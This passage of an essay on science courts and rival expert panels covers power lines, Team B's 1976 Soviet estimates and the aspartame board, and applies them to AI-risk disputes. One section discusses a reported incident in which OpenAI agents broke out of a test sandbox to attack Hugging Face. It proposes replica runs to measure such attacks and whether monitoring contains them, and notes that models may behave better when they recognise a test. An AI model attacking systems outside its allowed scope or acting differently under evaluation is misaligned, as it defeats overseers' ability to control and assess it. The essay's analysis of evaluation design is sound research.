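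Kantrowitz was right that the Minnesota case is not evidence of how well a hearing finds the truth. But his procedure needed the consent of both sides, so it is fair to judge it by how often it can get that consent. The farmers' demand for a wider inquiry also supports Casper's earlier point about who chooses the questions.

Robert Banks, who had written the state health department's report on the line, reached a more limited conclusion in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* (1980). He argued that a science court could help with narrow regulatory questions on which scientists disagree, but not once a controversy has reached the public. If he is right, organisers should look for disputes that few people have heard of, which would rule out most of the disputes people have proposed science courts for.

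### Who wants a hearing

Minnesota fits the pattern Mazur found in his trials, where only the side losing the policy fight was eager for a hearing. He concluded that such disputes are primarily political once they reach the public. He gives a similar example from patent law, where a company with a doubtful patent has good reason to prefer a judge who knows little about the technology to an expert arbitrator, who would see the patent's weakness.

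After the Syracuse exchange, the experts who thought the lines were safe declined as a group to continue. In the account Mazur wrote with Marino and Becker, one called the adversarial approach "anti-science" and another worried that an untried court might "go wrong". A third thought a hearing might give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility. That last reason may be self-serving, but it is serious, because a side that is right has something to lose by debating a poor case.

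Appeals to fairness are therefore unlikely to bring in the winning side. Reactor licensing, as Weinberg describes it, was more reliable. A company that wanted to build a nuclear reactor needed a licence from a board, so it took part in the board's hearings, where opponents could appear and cross-examine. By late 1977 Perpich had no comparable hold over the cooperatives, because they already had their licences. Whoever wants a hearing should arrange it while the sponsor still controls something the stronger side needs.

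### Who would refuse in a dispute over AI

Applying Mazur's rule to AI requires deciding who is winning. The Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times describes a recent White House agreement in which AI executives accepted voluntary internal controls, outside audits and more board oversight. People who think voluntary measures are roughly enough have the least to gain from a hearing. LeCun, who regards AI rule over humanity as science fiction, could object, as the Syracuse experts did, that a court would dignify the idea. Those who want binding limits are losing for now and would presumably agree to a hearing.

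The companies are hard to assign to one side. According to the same editorial, Anthropic, which develops AI models itself, warned in a regulatory filing that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies that see no use for a hearing today might ask for one if Congress were about to impose limits on them. Some of the most alarmed experts might also refuse to take part. If development continued during a hearing, Christiano would be in much the same position as the Minnesota farmers. He could reasonably ask for a pause first, and the companies could reasonably reply that the hearing is supposed to decide whether to pause.

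A side that holds the evidence privately can more easily refuse to take part. A critic of a power line can measure its field or run an experiment without the utility's permission, but the developer of an AI system usually holds the exact version of the model, the instructions it received, the record of what it did and the results of internal tests. Without these, outside critics can only make vague claims, which the developer can then dismiss as vague. The developer can also publish the evidence that suits it and withhold the rest, citing security or trade secrets. Some of those reasons will be genuine, since a detailed record of a successful attack would help other attackers.

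The Korea Times editorial urges Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities and safety incidents. That would inform officials but would not help the opposing advocate, who has to question the evidence. Reactor hearings had a milder version of this problem. Weinberg reports that Harold Green, a law professor, argued that the public's representatives usually knew less than the applicant. The government's technical staff partly made up for this by examining every application closely before the hearing, although Green thought the staff then sided with the applicant.

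For AI, a comparable arrangement would give independent examiners access to a company's evidence under a duty of secrecy and require them to answer written questions from both advocates. If the company still withheld something important, the judges could record that they made no finding because the company had not released the evidence, so that readers would not think science could not answer the question.

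### Wording a claim about the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a useful practice case because Christiano and LeCun both accept that it happened. The question is whether it revealed a property of the models or faults in how OpenAI supervised them.

A bad version of the claim would be "The break-in happened because OpenAI's models are dangerous, not because OpenAI supervised them badly." Like "likely" in the first Syracuse list, "dangerous" has no agreed test. The two explanations can also both be true, since the break-in required agents that would attack an outside system and a test environment that let them reach one.

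The opposite claim is no easier to refute. The editorial in The Korea Times attributes recent "rogue" AI incidents less to mysterious new capabilities than to flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can mitigate. That may be correct, but after almost any break-in somebody can name a precaution that would have prevented it. It would be hard to find evidence against the claim unless its supporters named the precautions in advance.

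A better version would be "In a sealed replica of the July test, with the same task and the same gaps in the sandbox, the same models will attack a system outside the test in at least 10 of 100 runs, even when their instructions state that all outside systems are off limits." The last condition separates the two explanations, because if the agents did what their makers had asked, as LeCun holds, a clear prohibition should stop nearly all the attacks. If the attacks continue, the July instructions cannot be the whole explanation.

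The judges would need the preserved models, the original instructions, the agents' activity records and enough detail about the sandbox to rebuild it. The two sides should agree before the runs on how to interpret the count. They might treat ten or more attacks as support, two or fewer as refutation, and anything in between as no finding. If the models truly attacked in 10% of runs, only about one in 500 such trials would produce two or fewer attacks.

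A second set of 100 runs could test supervision by keeping the original instructions but closing the gaps and adding a monitoring system that both sides had specified beforehand. If the models often attacked in the first set and the added controls stopped every attempt in the second, then the models had a worrying tendency that better supervision would have contained. The dispute would move on to whether such controls would also hold against more capable models, which is closer to what Christiano and LeCun disagree about but could not be settled by replaying July's events.

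One objection to this design is that the models might recognise the replica as a test and behave better than they did in July. The alarmed side could then reject a low count, much as those who drew up the Syracuse list could have answered a negative study by proposing another indicator. That side would have to say beforehand what would count as a faithful replica.

Casper's objection also applies, because ten in a hundred is convenient for a small experiment but may not be the rate that matters. A company that ran a million such tests at one attack per 10,000 runs would still have a hundred attacks to deal with. The official who commissioned the hearing should therefore set the threshold at the rate that would change the decision. A very low threshold would raise the same problem as Weinberg's mice, since showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about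 three million runs without an attack.

Hugging Face would have records of what happened on its own systems, but OpenAI would have most of the other evidence. If OpenAI declined to supply it, the advocates could test only models that anyone can use, in an environment built partly by guesswork. The results would provide some evidence about those models but would not settle the July question.

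## Choosing the advocates: Team B and the CIA in 1976

Minnesota's science court never met, so nobody found out how its advocates would have argued. In 1976, the year the Task Force published its plan, the US government set rival experts against each other over the Soviet Union's nuclear forces. Both sides worked from the same secret evidence, and historians can now check some of their claims against Soviet records. The exercise has a bad reputation mostly because of who was chosen for one panel, Team B.

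### The estimate and its critics

A National Intelligence Estimate was the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative document, a joint judgement on one subject for the president and senior officials. *Breaking the ONE* (Pulcini, 2022) describes how a small office of career analysts, retired officers, diplomats and academics wrote the estimates until 1973. The office collected drafts from the agencies, pushed them towards an agreed text and put any remaining dissent in footnotes. Like other single expert bodies, it had difficulty handling disagreement. Each year, in time for the defence budget, it produced an estimate of the Soviet forces that could attack the United States.

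The critics had a real grievance, because estimates in the late 1960s had predicted a smaller Soviet missile force than the one that appeared. But politicians also wanted particular answers. In 1969 the Nixon administration needed evidence of an imminent threat to justify a missile defence system. Its defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told Congress that a new Soviet missile had, or would soon have, several warheads that could each hit a separate target, and the estimators refused to agree. In 1973 William Colby, the director of central intelligence, who ran the CIA and issued the estimates, abolished the estimators' office and gave the work to individual officers, but the critics were still not satisfied.

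The most persistent critics of the CIA's estimates sat on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a part-time group of executives, retired officers and public figures that reviewed the intelligence agencies' work. Its members included Edward Teller, the physicist who helped develop the hydrogen bomb. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986), the Harvard historian of Russia who led the rival panel, mentions two things that worried the board. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter published evidence that the agencies had persistently underestimated the Soviet nuclear threat. At about the same time, the CIA raised its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy going to defence from 6–8% to 11–13%.

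The second was less alarming than it sounds, because the Russians had the same missiles as before and had paid more for them than the agency had estimated. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary in 1976, told President Ford that the agency had underestimated Soviet spending and overestimated Soviet efficiency, according to documents in the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*. "It makes no difference in their force strength," he said.

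In August 1975 the board's chairman proposed a competitive analysis to Ford, with outside experts as the second team. Colby objected that the year's estimate was already under way, and offered an internal review of past estimates on air defence, missile accuracy and Soviet objectives. According to a board official whom Pipes quotes, that review was so damning that Colby's successor, George Bush, had to accept a rival team. Pulcini's explanation is more political: Ford gave in while hard-liners in the Republican Party were challenging his candidacy. A White House official had dismissed a similar proposal in 1966, citing an outside panel that had greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear strength in 1957.

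### Twelve rules and three panels

Leo Cherne's *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board* sets out the ground rules. Cherne, an economist, chaired the board, but the State Department's notes show that one of Bush's own senior officials drafted the letter for the board to sign. Bush approved the draft on 26 May 1976 with the words "let her fly!! OK". The CIA therefore cannot complain that outsiders imposed the rules.

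Bush was to choose three issues and, in consultation with a committee of the board, a "B Team" for each. Team A was the group of analysts already writing that year's estimate. Each B Team would see all of Team A's information and work to the same timetable. The teams would exchange drafts and then meet. They were explicitly forbidden to seek compromise, so each would have to defend its use of evidence before "peers equally well versed in the technical details". Both could then revise their drafts, and each would comment in writing on the other's revision. Selected officials would receive the estimate, the rival reports and the comments, and a panel of senior readers would review the experiment afterwards.

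The plan for Team B was careful. It gave the challengers all the evidence, including the kind of private evidence that a critic of an AI company would lack. But nobody had to rule on the disputed claims or even list them. Mazur's version without judges would have required a list.

Two of the panels had technical subjects. One studied whether Soviet air defences could stop American bombers flying at low altitude, and the other how accurately Soviet missiles could hit their targets. The third panel studied Soviet strategic objectives, meaning what Soviet leaders wanted their nuclear forces for. It became so notorious that "Team B" usually means this panel alone.

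Accounts differ on who picked Team B's members. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes members of the advisory board as active in the selection. Pipes insisted that the CIA had chosen them. The agency found technical experts easily, but the first two people it approached to lead the objectives panel were unavailable, and Bush then settled on Pipes. The agency gave him a list of mostly military officers and defence scientists, from which he took two. He proposed nine more people, and the agency accepted seven.

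Team B included Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary who became a founder of the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher defence spending. It also included Paul Wolfowitz, then a young arms-control official, and General Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, which had consistently taken a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA. Pipes said he wanted people who understood politics as well as missiles, because he was convinced that Soviet leaders treated nuclear weapons as one tool of a grand political strategy. That is a reasonable way to choose experts, but it meant the panel started from this conviction, which should have been one of the questions in dispute.

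### A lawyer's brief

Before accepting, Pipes asked CIA officials whether his panel should judge between competing views or argue for an alternative to the official one. They told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the estimate. The members met on 18 August and agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief", according to the minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976).

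At the same meeting the panel agreed that the existing estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, including that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. The CIA put together the panel's library of documents only afterwards. This order of events weakens the later defence by Pipes, who cited the panel's work schedule as proof that the analysis came before the conclusions and remembered the first meeting as taking place a week later than it did. It does not prove that the members had already made up their minds about the Soviet Union, since several of them probably knew earlier estimates from government jobs.

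Excerpts in the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976) give the panel's mandate as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimates had found, but they also describe the result as a "responsible, non-partisan evaluation". The panel could not honestly produce both a lawyer's brief and a non-partisan evaluation. An official who mistakes a brief for an evaluation may not look for the other side's case.

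The mandate also called for argument in only one direction. If a team would argue that the threat is worse than the estimate whatever the evidence shows, readers learn nothing from its conclusion. They can learn only from the strength of its argument, which takes an able opponent or a good deal of expertise to assess.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection of Team B in a separate statement attached to the Senate committee's report. He argued that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had misled, so it made sense to recruit people who disagreed with them. He added that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles around 1960. He is right that advocates should believe the case they argue, as Kantrowitz also thought. His example would have been fairer still if the 1962 exercise had also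 included a team that believed in the gap.

In 1976 Team B was a panel of convinced hard-liners, while Team A was a committee drawn from agencies with a wide range of views, and its job was to agree on a balanced text. Senator Gary Hart pointed out that the Defense Department had more members on Team A than the CIA did. Next to Team B, it looked like a team of doves, which the Senate committee thought inaccurate. A moderate position will usually look like the opposite extreme if the organisers invite only one extreme to challenge it.

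### The confrontation and the leak

The teams exchanged drafts in late October and met at CIA headquarters on 5 November. Howard Stoertz, who headed Team A, sat at the back and let his junior analysts speak first, some of them barely out of graduate school. Pipes recalled that one of them was criticising Team B condescendingly when a member of the panel asked him a question, and that the analyst was unable to say a word. Pipes thought Team A was badly beaten, and he suspected that Bush then made it revise its draft.

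The Senate committee blamed the agencies for the mismatch because they had sent relatively junior specialists to face "prestigious and articulate" authorities. The rules had promised a meeting of peers. A young analyst's failure to answer on the spot is not evidence about Soviet missiles, and written comments would have given him time to find an answer. The rules provided for such comments, but Pipes and the committee's public report describe the oral confrontations and mention no written comments.

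It is unclear how much the confrontation changed the estimate that Bush signed on 21 December. Pipes thought the version he heard Team A present agreed with his panel "in all essential points". Stoertz replied, in a letter to the magazine that published Pipes's article, that the estimates had been growing more pessimistic for several years as evidence of Soviet programmes accumulated, and that his analysts had accepted some valid points without adopting Team B's views. The Senate committee also rejected a press claim that the estimate had turned around "180 degrees". Senator Malcolm Wallop, who supported Team B, complained that the 1976 estimate acknowledged Soviet thinking about winning wars but still measured both sides' forces by American ideas of deterrence. If Wallop was right, Pipes overstated how closely the estimate agreed with Team B.

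The Boston Globe described the secret exercise on 20 October, before the teams had met, and the New York Times reported it on its front page on 26 December. Nobody established who leaked it. On 2 December Pipes's panel discussed how to get its report to a wider audience, and Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks would be used to discredit the report.

The timing was bad because Jimmy Carter was about to become president. He had promised to continue talks on SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, and to cut the defence budget by $5 billion. Henry Kissinger, the outgoing secretary of state, called the exercise an effort to "sabotage SALT II". Pipes answered, fairly, that planning had begun long before anyone knew who would win the election. He also complained that journalists discussed his panel's motives and never whether it was right. But the government still kept the report classified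 ten years later, so journalists could not have checked its argument.

### Missile accuracy against the Soviet records

The accuracy panel's question, how accurate Soviet missiles were, could eventually be answered. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) compared American estimates with flight-test results and other data in Vitalii Kataev's papers, which are now at Stanford. Accuracy is usually measured as the radius of the circle around the target inside which half the warheads land, so a smaller number means a more accurate missile.

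| Soviet missiles | US estimate before Team B | US estimate afterwards | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First missiles with independently aimed warheads, deployed from 1974 | 470 m at best | About 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions, flight-tested from 1977 | 280 m, for missiles expected in the early 1980s | 220–280 m | 350–400 m |

After the exercise, the estimate for the first group moved further from the truth. Accuracy mattered because it determined whether Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles in their underground silos before launch. The chance that a warhead lands within a distance R of its target is 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²), where C is the accuracy figure in the table. Suppose that a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 400 metres (an invented figure), and that the Soviet Union aims two reliable warheads at each of 1,000 silos. About 250 silos survive at an accuracy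 of 400 metres, about 370 at 470 metres, and about 640 at 700 metres.

Podvig thinks the change from 470 to 400 metres mattered mainly in combination with a second mistake, made after the exercise. American analysts apparently mistook the improved versions tested in 1977 for the next generation of missiles and credited them with the accuracy expected of that generation. By 1981 officials estimated that a well-executed Soviet strike could destroy 75 to 80% of America's Minuteman silos. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached that capability in 1991.

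Projections of Soviet missile and warhead numbers had a mixed record. American intelligence counted deployed missiles well, and the Soviet total hardly changed, from 1,416 in 1976 to 1,398 in 1983. Warheads were harder to predict because new missiles carried several each. Some projections gave the Soviet Union up to 14,000 warheads on its land-based missiles by the mid-1980s, while the figures Podvig took from Kataev's papers add up to roughly 6,400 for 1985. The SALT II limits may explain part of the difference. Forecasts about bombers are harder to judge because no war tested them. One expert on air defence told a joint meeting of the B Teams that Soviet defences could probably cut the bombers getting through to 10–15% of the original force.

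The Senate committee had praised the two technical panels for constructive give-and-take, but the exchange did not lead to a better estimate of missile accuracy. In September 1976 Roland Herbst, who spoke for the accuracy panel, told the joint meeting that his group believed Soviet instruments were better than the estimate assumed. He also said there were no data on the guidance systems of two of the main missiles. With so little evidence, a science court should have reported that no finding was possible. Nobody in the 1976 exercise had the job of saying so, and the challengers' belief seems to have prevailed.

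### Soviet intentions

The objectives panel accused American analysts of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans would in their place. Many American strategists believed that nuclear weapons were useful only for deterrence, since each side could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. The panel argued that Soviet leaders rejected this idea, sought as much superiority as they could get, and believed that a nuclear war could be fought and won. It warned that the Soviet threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

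The panel's criticism of the estimates was stronger than its own account of Soviet aims. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), drafted in February by the intelligence community's own staff, checked the panel's report against estimates going back to 1960. The staff upheld the charge of mirror-imaging, concluding that Soviet planners had considered a deterrence-only doctrine under Khrushchev but dropped it in the mid-1960s, and that analysts had neglected the military writings that showed this. But they described the panel's view of Soviet aims as "asserted, not documented", and found no evidence that political pressure explained the low forecasts of the 1960s. The staff were defending their colleagues, so their concessions to Team B deserve more weight than their criticisms.

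Soviet sources give the panel less support. Podvig describes a fierce internal debate around 1970 that ended in a decision to put multiple-warhead missiles in hardened silos, so that enough would survive an attack to retaliate. In 1979 about 40% of the silos were still unhardened. Senior Soviet officers interviewed after the Cold War also denied that they had sought a first-strike capability, though officers have reasons to remember their plans as defensive. This evidence suggests that the panel was right that Soviet generals did not think like American theorists, but probably wrong about what that implied. Generals can write about winning a nuclear war because winning wars is their job, even if their government is building forces mainly to survive one.

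The panel's theory was also very hard to refute. According to its report, under Soviet doctrine the Party was to act cautiously and confuse the enemy while the balance of power was unfavourable, and to press its advantage when the balance improved. Restraint therefore fitted the theory as well as aggression did. Pipes used similar reasoning in 1986, when he explained the disappearance of Soviet boasts about victory as largely a response to the bad publicity that Team B had created. He may have been right, but it is hard to imagine what Soviet leaders could have said or done that would have counted against his view.

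### The Senate's verdict and Pipes's defence

The Senate committee thought outside review of the estimates was legitimate and should continue. It objected mainly that the objectives panel represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", which predetermined its outcome. The panel had also spent much of its effort criticising old estimates, although the agreement was to write alternatives to the 1976 one. The committee recommended broadly representative review groups, closer supervision, and estimates that stated differences of judgement openly.

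The committee explicitly did not ask who was right about the Soviet Union. Wallop called this illogical, since an estimate is good mainly if it is accurate. He had a point. The committee's praise for the technical panels shows what can go wrong when people judge a procedure only by how it was conducted. In 1978, however, the committee had no Soviet archives to consult, and it could see without them that a panel chosen for its opinion would deliver that opinion.

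Pipes in turn accused the committee of unfairness. Harold Ford, who had recently retired from the CIA, had drafted its report, and Pipes wrote that the first version accused his panel of conspiracy and leaking. The committee dropped the personal accusations after Pipes, Nitze and Graham objected. Pipes's complaint about Ford was reasonable, and it closely resembled the committee's complaint about Pipes.

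Pipes's broader defence was that events had vindicated the panel. He reported that studies under Carter had concluded that the Soviet Union was developing a first-strike capability, that American nuclear strategy changed in 1980, and that President Reagan's defence policy rested on the panel's premises. These developments show that the panel was influential, but the studies did not independently confirm its conclusions if they relied on the same accuracy estimates. His claim that later estimates were better has more support, because Stoertz agreed and gave the B Teams some of the credit, including for the greater attention to Soviet military doctrine.

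Team B still has defenders. When the Journal of Policy & Strategy reprinted the U.S. Department of State text in 2025, it claimed in an introductory note that official assessments had become "divorced from reality" and that mirror-imaging still distorts American judgements of adversaries. That criticism is fair for the forecasts of the 1960s, but the late-1970s estimates of missile accuracy were wrong in the opposite direction, which the journal does not mention.

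### Avoiding the same faults in a review of AI danger

A government that suspects its expert panel on AI is too complacent might ask a second team whether the evidence supports a more alarming view. If it recruits people who share Christiano's expectations, they will almost certainly say yes. A government with the opposite suspicion could get the opposite answer just as easily by recruiting people who share LeCun's. The sponsor should commission both teams or neither, and keep the panel's report as a separate document that neither team has to defend. The estimates reviewed in 1976 overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, but nobody asked a team to argue that they did.

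Each camp should nominate its own advocates, and the sponsor should check only their competence and whether they can handle secret material. The sponsor could instead assign neutral staff to argue a side, as some intelligence services later did in permanent devil's advocate units, though experimenters have found differences between assigned and sincere dissent. The AI dispute also has more than two positions. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate the probability of extinction, so they would be poor advocates for either team but might be the best critics of both.

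Motives would cause as much trouble as they did in 1976. A hearing on whether an AI system wants power could easily repeat the argument about Soviet intentions, because good behaviour in tests can mean either that the system is harmless or that it is hiding something. AI evaluators have a great advantage over Pipes and Stoertz because they can run the same model again under different conditions. The organisers should therefore have the teams argue about what a model does in specified circumstances, and require the side arguing that the model is dangerous to say in advance which results would reassure it. They should also rule out argument over whether a company's warnings are marketing or a critic is seeking fame, since written declarations of interest can cover those questions.

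Either side could have the less skilled team. Government evaluators in their twenties might face a laboratory's chief scientist, or a company might send its policy staff to answer a Turing Award winner. The organisers should match the teams by seniority, let a weaker team bring in outside help, and conduct the main exchanges in writing. If they also hold an oral session, they should give each side the hardest questions a few days before, since the purpose is to find out whether an answer exists.

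Someone also has to rule on the result, or at least respond to it. A company's board that received two confidential reports on whether to release a model could simply follow the one it preferred, so the rules could require a named person to state which disputed claims the board accepted and why. Team B, by contrast, wanted future teams to report directly to the president, with other agencies free to criticise only afterwards. An alarming report on AI would probably leak before the criticism arrived, so each team's report should circulate only with the other side's reply in the same document, along with a short public summary that both teams have approved.

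## Choosing the judges and using their findings

In the 1976 exercise, nobody had to rule on the claims that Team A and Team B disputed, so officials could believe whichever report they preferred. A science court has judges rule on such claims, so its organisers must decide who is fit to judge and what should happen when the judges find that the evidence does not settle a claim.

### Who should judge

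The Task Force wanted scientists from neighbouring fields as judges, and Kantrowitz hoped they would have fewer preconceived opinions. Two of the critics Jurs discusses thought this could not work. Nelkin doubted that anyone could select judges without predispositions. Richard Talbott thought the rule contradicted itself, because anyone competent to follow the technical argument would probably already have formed "rather clear and firmly held views" on it and so be ineligible.

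Choosing judges from neighbouring fields is a fairly good answer to Talbott, since following an argument takes less knowledge than producing one, especially when each advocate points out the other's mistakes. It is a weaker answer to Nelkin. Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, observed that molecular biologists, toxicologists and epidemiologists may honestly differ over what counts as an adequately controlled experiment. Two panels from different disciplines could therefore reach different findings on the same evidence, even if no member had a stake in the result. Organisers can reduce this problem by mixing disciplines on each panel. They could also ask candidates to write down how likely they think each disputed claim is, then let both advocates see the answers and object.

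Generalist judges, like those in ordinary courts, have no discipline to defend. But Drazan (1989), in *Special Juries in Toxic Tort Litigation*, argued that lawsuits over toxic substances are too complex for lay juries and judges, and proposed juries with scientific and medical training. Jurs would instead have Congress create a specialised federal court for the hardest scientific and technical cases. Permanent judges learn several technical fields over the years, so they don't need the basics explained in each case. Such a court suits a steady flow of similar lawsuits better than a company's single decision whether to release an AI model.

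Pamuk told Undark that the lay citizens on her jury would bring their own political beliefs, and that the scientists would expose the uncertainty in each other's views by asking questions. Political beliefs are appropriate when a jury chooses between a strict and a lenient lockdown, but they don't help it decide whether an impurity caused tumours in rats. Researchers have tested in experiments whether opposing advocates help judges who know less than the advocates do.

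The objection about prior views is stronger for AI than it was for saccharin. Many computer scientists have taken public positions on the risk, and some work for AI companies or depend on them for research money. The most useful neighbouring fields to draw judges from are probably statistics, computer security, and the safety engineering of aircraft and reactors. Judges from those fields could rule on whether a replica of OpenAI's July test was faithful and what the count of attacks implied. They could help much less with the question of whether progress will speed up once AI automates AI research, because no neighbouring field has a proven method for forecasting that.

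### Replacing the judges with a mediator

Casper thought the court needed no judges, because decision-makers without technical training could weigh the facts themselves. Mazur wanted to replace the judges with a mediator because the claims left over from his trials had all proved unanswerable. He did not test this against a panel of judges, and wrote that he only assumed judges would also have recognised the claims as unanswerable. Whether the data can resolve a claim also depends on how much evidence a judge demands, which Mazur did not specify.

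Jasanoff compared four reviews by US regulators and concluded that adversarial hearings harden differences of opinion, while negotiation leads experts towards a shared interpretation. In the most successful of the four, the FDA asked a panel of experts about sulfites, preservatives that had caused severe allergic reactions and some deaths. The panel's draft recommended warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, the food industry and scientists, the panel decided labels were not enough and recommended banning some uses, notably on fresh produce in salad bars. The FDA followed this advice and met no serious opposition.

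Four cases are not many, and sulfites were a fairly easy one because doctors had already documented the harm. In another case that Jasanoff counts as a success, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) won over its advisers on an ozone standard after it let them discuss policy as well as science, but she acknowledges that the agency had also improved its risk assessment in the meantime. Negotiation also suits disputes where a middle position makes sense, such as banning some uses of a preservative and allowing others. But if one expert puts the chance of an AI takeover at 50% and another at 1%, a negotiated figure of 20% would express neither view.

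### The aspartame board

The FDA has tried something close to a panel of scientist-judges, called a Public Board of Inquiry. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on their procedures, described it in 1985 as an alternative to a formal hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who conducts trial-like proceedings inside an agency. The FDA commissioner appointed three scientists to the board, two of them from names the parties had recommended. Scientists rather than lawyers did most of the work at the hearing. Like an administrative law judge's decision, the board's was an initial decision that the commissioner could overturn.

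The first board considered aspartame, an artificial sweetener made by G.D. Searle. The FDA had approved it in 1974, but objections kept it off the market. Before the hearing, university pathologists checked 12 of Searle's studies. According to GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, they found only minor discrepancies, and the FDA judged the remaining three studies usable as well. Checking the data first was sensible, because a hearing on what data mean goes badly if one side thinks the data are false. An AI company's test records would need the same kind of check.

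The board mainly considered whether aspartame could damage the brain through either of its amino acids, phenylalanine and aspartic acid, and whether it caused brain tumours in rats. Three university scientists heard the evidence in early 1980 and reported that September. They found that aspartame did not cause brain damage, but that Searle's studies had not ruled out tumours. They recommended against approval until researchers had studied the tumour question further.

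The board found only that the company had not shown a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, as the law required. It did not find that aspartame was hazardous, though UPI's (1987) description of a 3–0 vote to ban it gives that impression. The board also voted on whether to approve the product, which is a policy decision. Judges in Kantrowitz's science court would have been limited to the finding about the rats.

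The next commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, set the recommendation aside in July 1981, less than three months after taking office. According to UPI, three of the six members of an FDA team set up to help with the decision thought that Searle had not proved its case, and one of them, the statistician Satya Dubey, called the tumour data "worrisome". GAO later found no evidence that anyone had pressed Hayes to approve the product. Of 69 scientists who answered its questionnaire, 12 had major concerns about aspartame's safety.

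Hayes published his reasons for rejecting the panel's findings point by point, as an official who overrules a panel should. FDA's *Aspartame* (1981) includes a separate section on how often rats of the strain in question get brain tumours anyway. That rate matters because the same number of tumours is more alarming in a strain that rarely gets them. Jasanoff writes that the agency approved aspartame without waiting for more evidence, but according to a later FDA statement, Hayes had additional data from a Japanese study. Sending that study to the three board members and publishing their replies would have shown whether it answered their doubts.

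It is still hard to say who was right. The FDA pointed out that US brain cancers had been increasing since 1973, before aspartame was on sale, and that the trend levelled off after 1985. These figures count against a large effect but can't exclude a small one. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic, while a separate expert committee kept its existing limit on daily intake. *Clean Washing Aspartame* (2025), a report by the campaign group foodwatch, objects that the committee relied heavily on a single industry-funded study from 1981, and calls for the European Commission to ban the sweetener as a precaution.

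Jasanoff thinks the board was fairly successful at locating the disagreements but much less successful at giving the FDA an authoritative basis for a decision. Critics alleged biases on the board, even though two of its three members came from the parties' lists. Lawyers complained that the board's decision did not cite the hearing record. Jasanoff suspects the matter went fairly smoothly only because the FDA felt free to disregard the board.

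By 1985 the FDA had convened just one more board, on the contraceptive Depo-Provera. ACUS blamed much of the cost and delay on poor management and suggested changes, including more staff, a chair appointed at the start, direct communication between the board and the head of the agency, and written reasons for conclusions in important cases. Anyone setting up a panel on AI could adopt all of these changes at little cost.

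### The consensus conferences

In 1977 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, began a much longer experiment, a programme of conferences on medical treatments. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, modelled it on the science court. In *Consensus Development at NIH* (1993), Jacoby counted more than 100 conferences by then.

Planning each one took 12 to 15 months. A committee chose the questions, the speakers and a panel of 10 to 15 people, which included researchers, practising doctors, statisticians and members of the public. Panel members were not supposed to have a position to defend. Speakers presented evidence for a day and a half, and the panel wrote its statement on the afternoon and evening of the second day. On the third morning the audience commented on the draft, and a press conference followed.

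The conferences had no advocates or cross-examination. Speakers gave talks, as at any scientific meeting, and could not formally challenge each other. Jacoby thinks this weakened the results. He writes that the 1984 conference on lowering blood cholesterol did not represent the opposing view adequately, which damaged the credibility of its predictable advice. Large drug trials in the 1990s supported lowering cholesterol, so the panel was probably right, but doubters had little reason to accept its advice. In several conferences the chair was doing research on the topic or already had a position on it.

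A panel under pressure to agree can also agree on very little. The 1992 panel on removing gallbladders by keyhole surgery endorsed the operation as largely safe when done by a competent surgeon, but gave no guidance on how to find one while the technique was still spreading. Other statements came too late, such as the one from the 1981 conference on CT scanning, which was held after hospitals had already settled how they used the machines.

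Jacoby's best example is the 1983 conference on liver transplants. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, needed to know whether to pay for them. The panel received an analysis of the evidence well before the meeting, both sides were well represented, and Medicare agreed to pay soon after the statement appeared. It is hard to tell which of these features mattered most, but it probably helped a good deal that an agency was waiting for the answer. The Task Force's science court never had such an agency.

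NIH ended the conference programme in 2013. Jacoby had already suggested moving part of the work to another agency, and noted that other organisations were doing some of it. By 2013, bodies such as the US Preventive Services Task Force and the Cochrane network were publishing systematic reviews of medical evidence, which left the conferences with much less to add. The conferences' timetable would also suit AI disputes badly, because planning alone took longer than the six to twelve months within which Christiano sees a meaningful risk.

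### Burden and standard of proof

The aspartame board's verdict depended on a rule about proof as well as on the evidence from rats. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence falls short, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence has to be. Courts set both in advance. Scientists also have standards of proof, but they rarely discuss them as a choice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers follow a group of heavy users of a new sweetener. They expect 10 cases of a certain cancer if the sweetener is harmless and 15 if it raises the risk by half. They count 15. If the sweetener is harmless, chance alone would produce 15 or more cases about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff. Scientists who require 95% confidence would therefore conclude that the study has not shown harm.

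A civil court decides whether harm is more likely than not. A count of exactly 15 is about three times as likely if the sweetener raises the risk by 50% as if it is harmless. A judge who began with even odds would now put the probability of harm at about 75% and rule against the manufacturer, reaching the opposite verdict from the same evidence.

| Standard for finding harm | Cases needed | Chance of condemning a harmless sweetener | Chance of missing a harmful one |
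|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not, from even odds | 13 | 21% | 27% |
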